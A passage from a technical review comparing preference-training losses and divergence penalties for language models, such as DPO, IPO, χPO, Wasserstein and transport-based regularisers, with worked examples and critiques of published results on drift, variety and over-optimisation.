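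### Near-certain preferences

DPO can also let the policy drift too far on the two responses it does control. Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, so the preferred response appears to win every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% win rate requires an infinite difference in reward. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that no finite β can offset an infinite reward, so the lowest-loss policy never gives the rejected response. They suggest that RLHF is less exposed because its reward model underfits the labels in practice, giving finite rewards that the KL penalty can offset.

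Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a fixed target:

loss = [Δ(w) − Δ(l) − 1/(2τ)]²

Here τ is the coefficient on the KL penalty, as β is in DPO. The loss rises when the gap is too large as well as when it is too small. The two methods aim for these gaps when repeated judgements of one pair agree to different degrees:

| Share of judgements for the preferred response | DPO's target gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's target gap, τ = 0.1 |
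|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

IPO gets this bound by maximising the average probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, whereas DPO in effect maximises log-odds, which have no ceiling. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and judges always prefer the first, IPO's optimum gives the first 62% of the time at a τ of 1 and 99% at a τ of 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it every time, whatever the coefficient. The researchers saw the same contrast when they trained small policies on three ranked responses, but their paper contains no language-model experiments.

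IPO's guarantee of a single best policy assumes that the training pairs cover every response the reference model can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that with three possible responses and data on only two, any policy with the right ratio between those two has the lowest possible loss, however much probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) likewise criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses but not each one's distance from the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the reverse KL of a policy with minimal IPO loss can be unbounded. In the earlier example, log-ratios of −2 and −7 would meet IPO's target of 5, but the preferred response would be only 0.135 times as likely as before fine-tuning.

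*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also identifies a drawback of the fixed target, which is that a policy can reach zero loss and still favour the rejected response. If the reference model makes the rejected response 400 times as likely as the preferred one, the log-probability gap is about 6 nats. With a target of 5 nats, a policy with zero loss still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely.

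### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, so a pair stops affecting training once its gap reaches 1/β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

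For all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as KL from the reference model increased. Many runs with a weak constraint peaked after a quarter of the training data and got worse as KL kept rising, so even a single pass over the data can be too much.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other losses for the same coefficient and over-optimised less, as its derivation predicts. The 1B model reached much higher KL and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9B model with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Because model size made this difference, and the largest model in any of the experiments on these losses had 8 billion parameters, the results may not apply to current models.

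Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to win rate. DPO models are known to exploit preference data by producing longer responses. Penalising length changed the balance between KL and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation.

The researchers attribute this drift to the loss having too many solutions. Suppose one labeller prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers response 2 to response 1, and nobody judges response 3. Any policy that keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 minimises the loss. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, a policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has the same loss as (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). To see whether training finds such solutions, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on one preference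 between two short sequences. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### When the data cover few responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak when the data cover few of the responses a policy might learn to give. Their chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces each log-ratio in the DPO loss, ln(π/ref), with

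π/ref + ln(π/ref)

and clips the difference between the two responses' values. The extra term comes from adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. Raising a response from 100 to 200 times its reference probability increases the KL charge per sample by only 15%, but it doubles the chi-squared charge. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model does. With the extra term, the limit is roughly 11 times.

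One of their examples shows why this helps. A reference model has one decent response, one common worthless response, and two rare responses, of which one is excellent and the other worthless. The learner knows all this except which rare response is which. With 100 pairs sampled from the reference model, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, in which case the data can't settle the question. If the learner then guesses wrong, these are the resulting policies at a β of 0.1:

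| | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Rare, worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| Common, worthless | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Mean true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO puts most of its probability on a response that nobody has judged, and the result is worse than the reference model. Both responses in the data become less likely, so a wrong guess about unseen responses can also make likelihoods fall. χPO learns the same wrong reward but puts much less probability on the unjudged response. A larger β would also protect DPO here, but it would limit justified changes too, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no β works well for DPO in a harder version of the problem.

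The general guarantee for χPO is that, given enough pairs, it does nearly as well as any policy that the reference model covers well. The guarantee requires that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the network can represent the penalised optimum. It also requires a bound on implicit rewards, so that no policy the network can represent makes any response too much more likely than it is under the reference model.

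A language model doesn't automatically satisfy that last assumption. For the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −5, the χPO loss is 0.549, almost the same as DPO's 0.554. The new term has little effect on responses that have become less likely, so the loss still allows both to fall. Only the assumed bound rules out moving the lost probability to a one-in-a-million response, since the clipping in the loss applies only to training pairs. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the assumption does no harm in theory, because the optimal policy satisfies it, but they accept that excluding every policy that violates it may be difficult in practice.

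They tested χPO on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the same Reddit summarisation data. GPT-4o judged the win rates, in per cent:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β, which is unsurprising, since it adds a second penalty with the same coefficient. The best final scores of the two methods differ by less than the standard error. On this evidence, χPO makes a poor choice of β or too much training far less costly, but it doesn't produce a better model than well-tuned DPO.

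### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler fix targets the falling likelihood directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the SFT loss on preferred responses to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − α ln π(w)

Lambert explains that this keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected text. In the running example, DPO's loss falls by 0.139 while the preferred response loses 2 nats, so the combined loss rises if α is above 0.07. Code that averages the likelihood term over tokens needs a much larger α. For a 100-token response, 2 nats is 0.02 per token, so α would have to exceed 7.

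A loss term that raises the likelihood of preferred responses can limit drift, depending on where those responses came from. If they are typical of the reference model's output, the term amounts to a forward KL penalty towards the reference. If a stronger model or a human wrote them, it pulls the policy towards that author's distribution, which may be far from the reference.

The evidence on how well an added SFT term limits drift is mixed. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the preference pairs raised refusals more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that DPO with a likelihood term on the reference model's responses can still over-optimise. The two results are compatible, because the proof concerns a worst case in which the data contain no information about the responses that matter, while refusals were plentiful in the safety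 data. Existing guarantees for the method require a convex set of policies, meaning that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks don't meet this condition.

### Losses with no reference model

Some later methods drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions two of them in its survey of preference losses. They are SimPO (Meng and colleagues, 2024) and ORPO (Hong and colleagues, 2024), which incorporates preference learning into SFT.

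SimPO trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by at least a set margin. Suppose both averages start at −1, and training moves the preferred response to −1.5 and the rejected one to −3. With a β of 2 and a margin of 1, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.13, even though a preferred response of 100 tokens has become about 10²² times less likely. The loss doesn't depend on the starting model, so only the learning rate, the number of updates and the choice of data limit drift. The margin doesn't cap the gap between the averages as IPO's target does, because the loss keeps falling beyond it.

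ORPO adds a penalty based on the odds of the two responses to the ordinary SFT loss. The SFT loss resists a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, much like the term that Pang and colleagues add to DPO. But ORPO usually starts from the pretrained model and combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so it has no SFT model to stay close to, and the SFT loss pulls it towards the training responses. As the Olmo 3 results showed, SFT alone can account for most of the loss of variety.

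Razin and colleagues extend their analysis of falling likelihood to SimPO but leave ORPO as an open question. Developers can still measure drift from the starting model, even though neither loss uses that model.

### Training on fresh pairs

All of these losses act only on responses in the dataset, but the policy can move probability to others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single DPO update and finds that it raises a response's probability when labellers prefer that response more often than the current policy's implicit reward predicts. There is no such signal for responses that never appear in the data.

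Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy and has people or a judge model label them. If probability has moved to a bad response, that response now appears in the samples, loses comparisons and becomes less likely. The new pairs correct the implicit reward where the policy has moved, but the loss still doesn't include a measurement of KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues accept that online methods can reduce over-optimisation, but note that gathering new feedback is costly and often impractical.

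Sampling from the model being trained doesn't guarantee useful pairs either. The refusal experiment drew its pairs from the models' own responses, and training on them was harmful because a model that usually refuses tends to produce two refusals. That experiment sampled its pairs only once, before training, so later rounds might have included the new unsafe answers. But as a model's responses become more alike, an online method has to select pairs with distinct responses or risk causing the same displacement.

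## Would another divergence or a transport distance preserve more?

Researchers have tried replacing reverse KL as the measure of drift with other divergences, which penalise different changes in probability, and with transport distances, which also account for how similar two outputs are. These replacements change what a policy keeps, but few published comparisons hold the alignment gain fixed, and some implement the penalties in a way that favours one method over another.

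### What each divergence penalises

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio u = π(y)/ref(y):

D(π, ref) = Σ ref(y) f(u)

The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the distributions match. The slope of f determines how much the penalty changes when a response becomes slightly more likely. The table shows this change for a response that the policy gives 100 times less often than the reference model and for one it gives 100 times more often, relative to the change when the two models give a response equally often.

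| Divergence | f(u) | Cost at u = 0.01 | Cost at u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u ln u | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | −ln u | −99 | 0.99 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) | u ln u − (u + 1) ln[(u + 1)/2] | −3.9 | 0.68 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | −2.0 | 198 |

A negative penalty favors making the response more likely again. Forward KL strongly penalizes driving a response's probability toward zero but barely penalizes raising it. JS, the sum of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two, penalizes such drops about as much as reverse KL does, but its penalty for raising a response's probability never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it penalizes every move equally. Chi-squared mainly penalizes large increases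 in the probability of rare responses, which is why χPO adds it to the KL penalty.

A fair comparison between penalties needs equal rewards. In the earlier example, a prompt has a poor, a fair and a good response with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Choosing a separate β for each divergence so that the optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.5 gives:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
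| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.75 |
| Reverse KL | 0.093 | 0.314 | 0.593 | 0.89 |
| JS | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.661 | 0.88 |
| Forward KL | 0.185 | 0.130 | 0.685 | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |

Forward KL leaves twice as much probability as reverse KL on the reference model's most likely response, but that response is the poor one here, and the policy's entropy is slightly lower. Chi-squared gives the poor response zero probability. The table omits total variation because its effect is all-or-nothing. The policy doesn't change when β is above 2, and when β is just below 2, the entire 0.70 probability moves from the poor response to the good one.

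### Other divergences in DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other divergences. For a suitable f, the optimal policy satisfies

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/ref(y)) + constant

where f′ is the slope of f. The constant cancels when two rewards are compared, as Z does in DPO, which gives a loss called f-DPO:

loss = −ln σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Reverse KL gives ordinary DPO. The derivation fails if the optimum can give a response exactly zero probability, because the policy then no longer determines that response's reward. In the example above, chi-squared would give the poor response zero probability whether its reward was 0 or −10. f-DPO therefore excludes chi-squared and total variation. χPO can use chi-squared because the KL term it keeps prevents exact zeros.

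Changing f doesn't stop both responses from becoming less likely. In the previous section, a pair with log-ratios of −2 and −5 had the same DPO loss as a pair with log-ratios of 2 and −1. With forward KL and a β of 0.1, the first pair's loss is below one millionth and the second's is 0.57, so the pair in which both responses became less likely now has the lower loss. The loss also still covers only the responses in the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a method called SPO that addresses this by adding a KL term computed over the model's entire output distribution.

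Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. The α-divergences in the table lie between reverse and forward KL. The table gives distinct word pairs as a share of all word pairs.

| Divergence | Accuracy (%) | Predictive entropy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
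| JS | 66.8 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gave the most variety and the lowest accuracy, 54.3%. That is close to guessing if accuracy means the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, as it usually does for DPO. JS kept nearly all of reverse KL's accuracy but added little variety.

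The apparent trade-off between divergences may partly reflect how far each policy moved. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred response keeps its original probability. With forward KL, the modeled probability of the preference reaches 95% once the rejected response is about 30 times less likely than it was originally. With ordinary DPO, which uses reverse KL, the rejected response must become about six trillion times less likely. A forward KL run can therefore stop learning from a pair much sooner, and reverse KL with a larger β might give a similar mix of accuracy and variety. The table has only one result per divergence, so it can't rule this out.

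Accuracy also didn't predict which responses a judge preferred. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that GPT-4 scores, the JS model beat the reverse KL model despite being slightly less accurate. It also beat the α-divergence model, which did slightly better than the forward KL model. On this evidence JS is a reasonable alternative to reverse KL, but these comparisons come from one small model and the gain in variety was slight.

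Wang and colleagues also prove that a policy close to a well-calibrated model must be fairly well calibrated. For KL, the expected calibration error can rise by at most 2√(2 KL). This error can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL passes 0.125 nats, and guaranteeing a rise of no more than 0.1 requires a KL of about 0.001. The theorem therefore covers only very small drift. Their experiments also provide useful evidence, since calibration error grew during training and a larger β slowed the growth.

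### What distillation shows about entropy

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. There is no reward pulling the student elsewhere, so it isolates the effect of the divergence. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that when training with forward KL has settled,

student entropy = teacher entropy + remaining KL(teacher || student)

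on average over the training contexts. If the teacher has an entropy of 1.0 nats and the student still differs from it by 0.2 nats, the student's entropy is 1.2 nats. The proof uses the fact that a student at an optimum can't lower its loss by scaling all its token scores up or down. This condition makes the student's entropy equal to its cross-entropy with the teacher, which is the teacher's entropy plus the remaining KL.

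Reverse KL has no such identity. In a small simulated language model, reverse KL usually pushed the student's entropy below the teacher's, but it raised the student's entropy when the teacher was too hard to match. A family of divergences between forward and reverse KL changed entropy smoothly early in training and abruptly at convergence.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the policy and reference differ substantially. For a reference of (0.8, 0.2) and a policy of (0.79, 0.21), reverse KL is 0.000309 nats and forward KL is 0.000305, and their gradients are almost the same too. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so the policy would behave much the same with either. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the direction of KL matters less for flexible models than is usually assumed.

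Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 instruction-tuned teachers into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the student or the teacher generated the training responses. The source of the responses had a third to a half as much effect on entropy as the choice of divergence, with the student's own responses raising it slightly. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent.

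Their results also help explain why SFT can remove so much variety even though its loss is a form of forward KL. In the OLMo 2 models, SFT lowered entropy everywhere they measured it. Forward KL keeps the student's entropy above the teacher's, but in SFT the example responses act as the teacher, and their entropy is low. A mass-covering divergence preserves the variety of its target distribution, so the choice of target can matter more than the choice of divergence.

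Self-distillation makes this problem worse because the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information about how to solve the task. That information makes the teacher's output distribution more concentrated, the student is trained to match it, and the next teacher's distribution is more concentrated still. When Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct this way on chemistry questions, its entropy collapsed with reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the latest student, but updating the teacher slowly prevented this. Among runs that didn't collapse, the settings changed performance by only a few percentage points.

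Preference training adds a reward, so the entropy identity no longer holds for the policy. But the divergence still controls entropy only where the policy has moved away from its target.

### Distances that take similarity into account

f-divergences don't account for how similar responses are in meaning. Suppose the reference model gives the next token as "cat", "kitten" or "table" with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). One policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Both policies have a reverse KL of 2.46 nats from the reference, and every other f-divergence is also the same for both, even though "kitten" is much closer in meaning to "cat" than "table" is.

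A transport distance, also called a Wasserstein distance, starts from a chosen distance between each pair of tokens. To turn one distribution into the other, probability has to move between tokens, and the transport distance is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance. Each policy here moves 0.85 of the probability. If "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart and "table" is 1.0 from both, the transport distance is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 for "kitten" and 0.85 × 1.0 = 0.85 for "table". If every two different tokens were 1 apart, the transport distance would equal the total variation, which is 0.85 for both.

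A transport distance stays finite when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other produces, while KL becomes infinite. Papers on this approach often mention this advantage, but it matters less for language models because a softmax never outputs an exact zero.

A transport penalty doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Suppose the reward for "kitten" is 0.3 higher than for the other two tokens and β is 1. Moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" adds 0.2 to the penalty and 0.3 to the reward per unit, so the optimal policy moves all of it. The penalty does keep probability on "table" from moving to "kitten", so the optimum is (0, 0.95, 0.05) for "cat", "kitten" and "table". With reverse KL and the same β, the optimum is (0.885, 0.066, 0.049).

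Similarity between token vectors is also an imperfect guide to similarity in meaning. Words such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and can have similar vectors, but swapping them reverses the meaning of a sentence.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a transport distance between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions. The method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), computes this distance at every position of a sampled response.

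The cost of moving between two tokens is the distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. WPR takes the embeddings from the frozen SFT model, so these distances don't change during training.

Finding the cheapest transport plan exactly is too slow to repeat for every token, so WPR adds a small bonus for spreading mass over many routes:

minimise Σ P_ij C_ij − (1/λ) H(P)

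P_ij is the mass moved between token i in the policy and token j in the reference, C_ij is its cost, and H(P) is the plan's entropy. The result, called the Sinkhorn distance, approaches the exact transport distance as λ grows. Na and colleagues use a λ of 100.

The best plan has the form P_ij = u_i exp(−λC_ij) v_j, where u and v are lists of positive scaling factors. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every factor at 1. It sets u so that the plan's rows sum to the policy's probabilities, then sets v so that its columns sum to the reference model's, and repeats until the factors converge.

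The penalty for token i is then φ_i = (1/λ) ln u_i, which measures how much the distance would grow if the policy gave that token slightly more probability. WPR subtracts βφ from the reward for the sampled token, and PPO maximizes the resulting reward. The paper's formula for φ has a minus sign, which contradicts its definition of u and would reward drift. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's measured penalties rise with KL.

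In the example with cats, these are the extra penalties on the overused token compared with "cat", at a λ of 100:

| Sinkhorn iterations | "Kitten" | "Table" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.228 | 1.028 |

For the first few iterations, the penalty depends only on the probabilities. Later it also depends on how far probability is moved, and short moves settle before long ones.

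The last step is truncation. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 66 billion pairs, so WPR stores transport costs only for each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treats all other moves as impossible. At each position, it keeps the 128 most likely tokens under each model and the sampled token, then combines the rest into one dummy token. With these shortcuts, WPR increased training time by 2.5%, from 4.48 to 4.59 hours per 1,000 steps, and peak memory by 23%, from 64 to 79 GB. Zucchet and Linderman found that similar truncation in distillation can raise or lower entropy depending on how it handles the less likely tokens, so WPR's truncation may also have side effects.

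### Is the leftover term constant?

Na and colleagues' Theorem 2 says that maximising reward minus φ is equivalent to maximising reward minus the full distance, because the two objectives differ only by a constant. The full distance is

Σ φ_i π_i + Σ ψ_j ref_j − 1/λ

where ψ_j = (1/λ) ln v_j. WPR drops the second and third terms. The third is constant, but the second isn't, because ψ changes whenever the policy does.

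For a single next-token choice, this doesn't affect the gradient. Because φ and ψ are already optimal, a small change in either has no first-order effect on the distance, and the gradient with respect to the policy's probabilities is exactly φ. WPR holds φ constant during each update, which gives the correct gradient direction.

The dropped term can matter over a whole response. An early token affects which contexts come later, so its update should account for the drift it leads to. The penalty for a later context should be the full distance there, but WPR uses only the average of φ. That average is partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every φ and subtracting it from every ψ leaves the distance unchanged. In the exact-transport version of the "kitten" example, where the distance is 0.17, one valid choice of φ gives a penalty of 0.18 and another gives 1.18. If the offset varies between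 contexts, training can push the model toward or away from a context for reasons unrelated to drift.

So the theorem holds to first order within one context but not for the whole objective. The published experiments don't show how large the resulting error is.

### How WPR compares with other penalties

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to hold helpful and harmless conversations (HH). For each penalty, they searched for a β that kept training stable and reported the best model. A version of GPT-4 judged the win rates, shown here in per cent:

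| Penalty | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH, against SFT | HH, against reverse KL | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – | 4.000 |
| Forward KL | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 | 4.247 |
| JS | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 | 4.197 |
| α = 0.5 | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 4.256 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 | 4.072 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 | 4.144 |
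| WPR | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 | 4.272 |

WPR came first in every column, but the comparison with the other f-divergences isn't fair. For those penalties, Na and colleagues put f(u)/u in the reward. The average of f(u)/u is the right divergence, but PPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so the correct quantity is the slope f′(u). The two differ by just a constant only for reverse KL. Using f(u)/u is the same error as putting k3 in the reward.

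With a reference of (0.8, 0.2), a policy of (0.5, 0.5) and f(u)/u in the reward, chi-squared pulls the policy back towards the reference about a fifth as hard as it should. JS and the α-divergence pull about a tenth as hard as they should, total variation doesn't pull at all, and forward KL pushes the policy further away. On TL;DR, the five penalties rank in roughly this order by win rate against SFT. A different β could compensate for a weak pull but not for a reversed one. The HH results don't follow this order, perhaps because some of the chosen penalties were very weak. For instance, forward KL had a β of 0.0001.

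Wang and colleagues had already found that PPO was unstable with forward KL or JS in the reward and worked better with the penalty in the loss. They attributed the instability to the penalty's wide range of values, but the wrong gradient may have contributed. Either way, the poor results for other divergences in the WPR comparison are weak evidence of how well they would work if implemented correctly.

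The comparison with reverse KL doesn't have this problem, but it is small. Each win rate comes from five samples of 50 prompts, or 250 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. WPR's 60.8% and 61.6% are clearly above 50% for these trained models, but repeating the judging doesn't show how much results would vary if the models were retrained. WPR's other win rates were lower, at 53.2% on TL;DR with Gemma-7B, which is within the margin of error, and 56.0% on HH with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat.

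On 5,000 programming problems, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% on its first attempt with WPR, 8.32% with reverse KL and 7.84% before reinforcement learning. WPR's lead over reverse KL is about 24 problems. Rewards and first-attempt scores improved at all three difficulty levels, but the gain is small enough that confirming it would require repeated training runs.

It is also unclear how much of WPR's benefit comes from taking meaning into account. During training on TL;DR, its penalty correlated at 0.92 with the KL penalty. Its correlation with the similarity in meaning between the policy's and reference model's responses was somewhat higher than KL's (0.22 against 0.17 on TL;DR, and 0.17 against 0.02 on HH), but all four correlations are weak. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference to the win rate, which was 64.4% with cosine distance.

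The number of Sinkhorn iterations mattered more. The win rate against reverse KL was 60.8% with ten iterations, 32.8% with five and 53.6% with thirty. Na and colleagues report an average distance of about 3.6 between the embeddings of likely next tokens. If the transport costs in training were on that scale, a move like the one to "table" would need more than 60 iterations at a λ of 100, and ten would give a penalty that depends mostly on the probabilities. However, they report that the algorithm converged on HH, where they allowed 50 iterations, so they may have rescaled the costs. Training with the same costs randomly reassigned to different pairs of tokens would directly test whether similarity helps.

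These experiments mostly measure how much the responses improved rather than how much of the original model was preserved. With WPR, the ten most likely next tokens were closer together in embedding space (3.59 apart on average) than with reverse KL (3.78). Na and colleagues interpret this as greater semantic coherence, but it could also mean that the policy's likely continuations are less varied.

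### PLOT pulls towards a different target

In *PLOT*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026) add a transport term to existing losses such as SFT and DPO, and state that it preserves the model's original distribution. However, the term measures the distance from the policy's next-token distribution to a target built from preference data, and it doesn't contain the reference model.

To build the target, PLOT counts how often each token appears in preferred and rejected responses and subtracts the second frequency from the first. Some differences are negative, so it subtracts the lowest difference from all of them and divides by the total. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the target probability of a token with difference d is

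(1/n) × (1 + d/m)

where m is the size of the largest negative difference. A token that never appears in the data has a difference of zero and gets a probability of 1/n. If the largest positive difference is the same size as the largest negative one, the most favoured token gets only 2/n. For Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is 0.0016%. The target is therefore close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and it is the same for every prompt and position. A fluent model's next-token distribution is nothing like this.

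PLOT's cost function also discards most of the information in the embeddings. The cost of moving between two tokens depends only on the difference between the lengths of their vectors, not on their directions. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (3, 4) and the vector for "table" is (−3, −4). They point in opposite directions, but swapping the two words has zero cost because both vectors have length 5. If the vector for "kitten" has length 6, swapping "cat" with "kitten" has a higher cost than swapping it with "table".

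This simplification makes the method fast. With tokens sorted by length, the transport distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions, so PLOT needs no Sinkhorn iterations and added only 2.7% to DPO's training time. But the policy affects the term only through how much probability it puts on tokens of each length.

Adding PLOT lowered the attack success rate in all 72 comparisons that Zhu and colleagues ran, which covered three models, four training methods and six kinds of attack designed to elicit harmful responses. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained with DPO, the rate fell from 8.5% to 4.4% for direct harmful requests and from 30.1% to 26.8% for the strongest attack.

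Most of this improvement didn't depend on the embeddings. When Zhu and colleagues treated every pair of different tokens as equally far apart, the two rates were 4.9% and 27.3%, so about 87% of each reduction remained. With equal distances between tokens, the transport distance is total variation. PLOT's example responses also contain more refusals, which lower attack success but can make a model less useful if it also refuses harmless requests.

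Replacing the transport distance with KL divergence produced infinite values. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the many tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that PLOT's target gives exactly zero probability to the token with the lowest difference, while the policy always gives it some, so KL(policy || target) is always infinite. JS divergence stays finite. In a smaller test, it reduced the success rate for direct requests to 5.8%, compared with 8.6% for DPO alone and 4.3% for PLOT.

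The evidence that PLOT preserves ability is weak. Zhu and colleagues say that it maintains fluency and coherence, but they report no separate measurement of either. Their only test of general ability after harmlessness training is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares responses to ordinary instructions, with a correction for the advantage of longer responses. The win rate was 17.9% before training, 13.6% after DPO and 14.1% after DPO with PLOT. Both trained models lost more than a fifth of the original score, and the 0.5-point difference between them is less than half the reported error of 1.1 points on each score, so adding PLOT made no clear difference to the loss.

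A second set of results does show better mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 67.5% with DPO and 68.4% with PLOT. But for these tests, Zhu and colleagues trained on preference data about logic and problem solving. The gains show that the model learned from that data, but not that it kept abilities the training didn't target.

### Transporting rewards or hidden states

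Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), as *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes it, compares the distributions of rewards for preferred and rejected responses rather than moving tokens or probabilities. It trains the model so that preferred responses exceed any given reward threshold at least as often as rejected ones, with some tolerance. Because rewards are single numbers, transport only requires sorting both sets and matching them in order. AOT makes preferences hold across a whole batch and not just within each pair, but the transport itself doesn't keep the policy close to its reference.

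Seneque and colleagues' ENIGMA replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the transport distance from a frozen reference model. It averages each model's internal vectors over each response, then measures the distance between the two models' sets of averages. Two models can have similar averages and still give different answers, so the penalty doesn't directly limit drift in the output distribution.

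The researchers trained Gemma-3-1B-IT twice with written editorial principles, changing only the opposing principles that the method uses for contrast. In the table, output drift is the JS divergence between next-token distributions at the last token.

| | Output drift | Transport distance | TruthfulQA (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 38.1 | 13.6 |
| Rewritten contrasts | 0.149 | 0.036 | 50.2 | 20.5 |
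| Original contrasts | 0.008 | 0.064 | 24.0 | 23.7 |

Of the two models, the one with much less output drift moved further by transport distance, and it lost more than a third of its TruthfulQA score. The benchmark scores call for caution because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a correct answer to some questions, and all three GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

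ENIGMA's results can't show whether the transport penalty helped. The comparison runs left out both the penalty and a separate term that rewards responses for reflecting the written principles, so either omission could explain the differences.

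## Does staying close in KL preserve capability?

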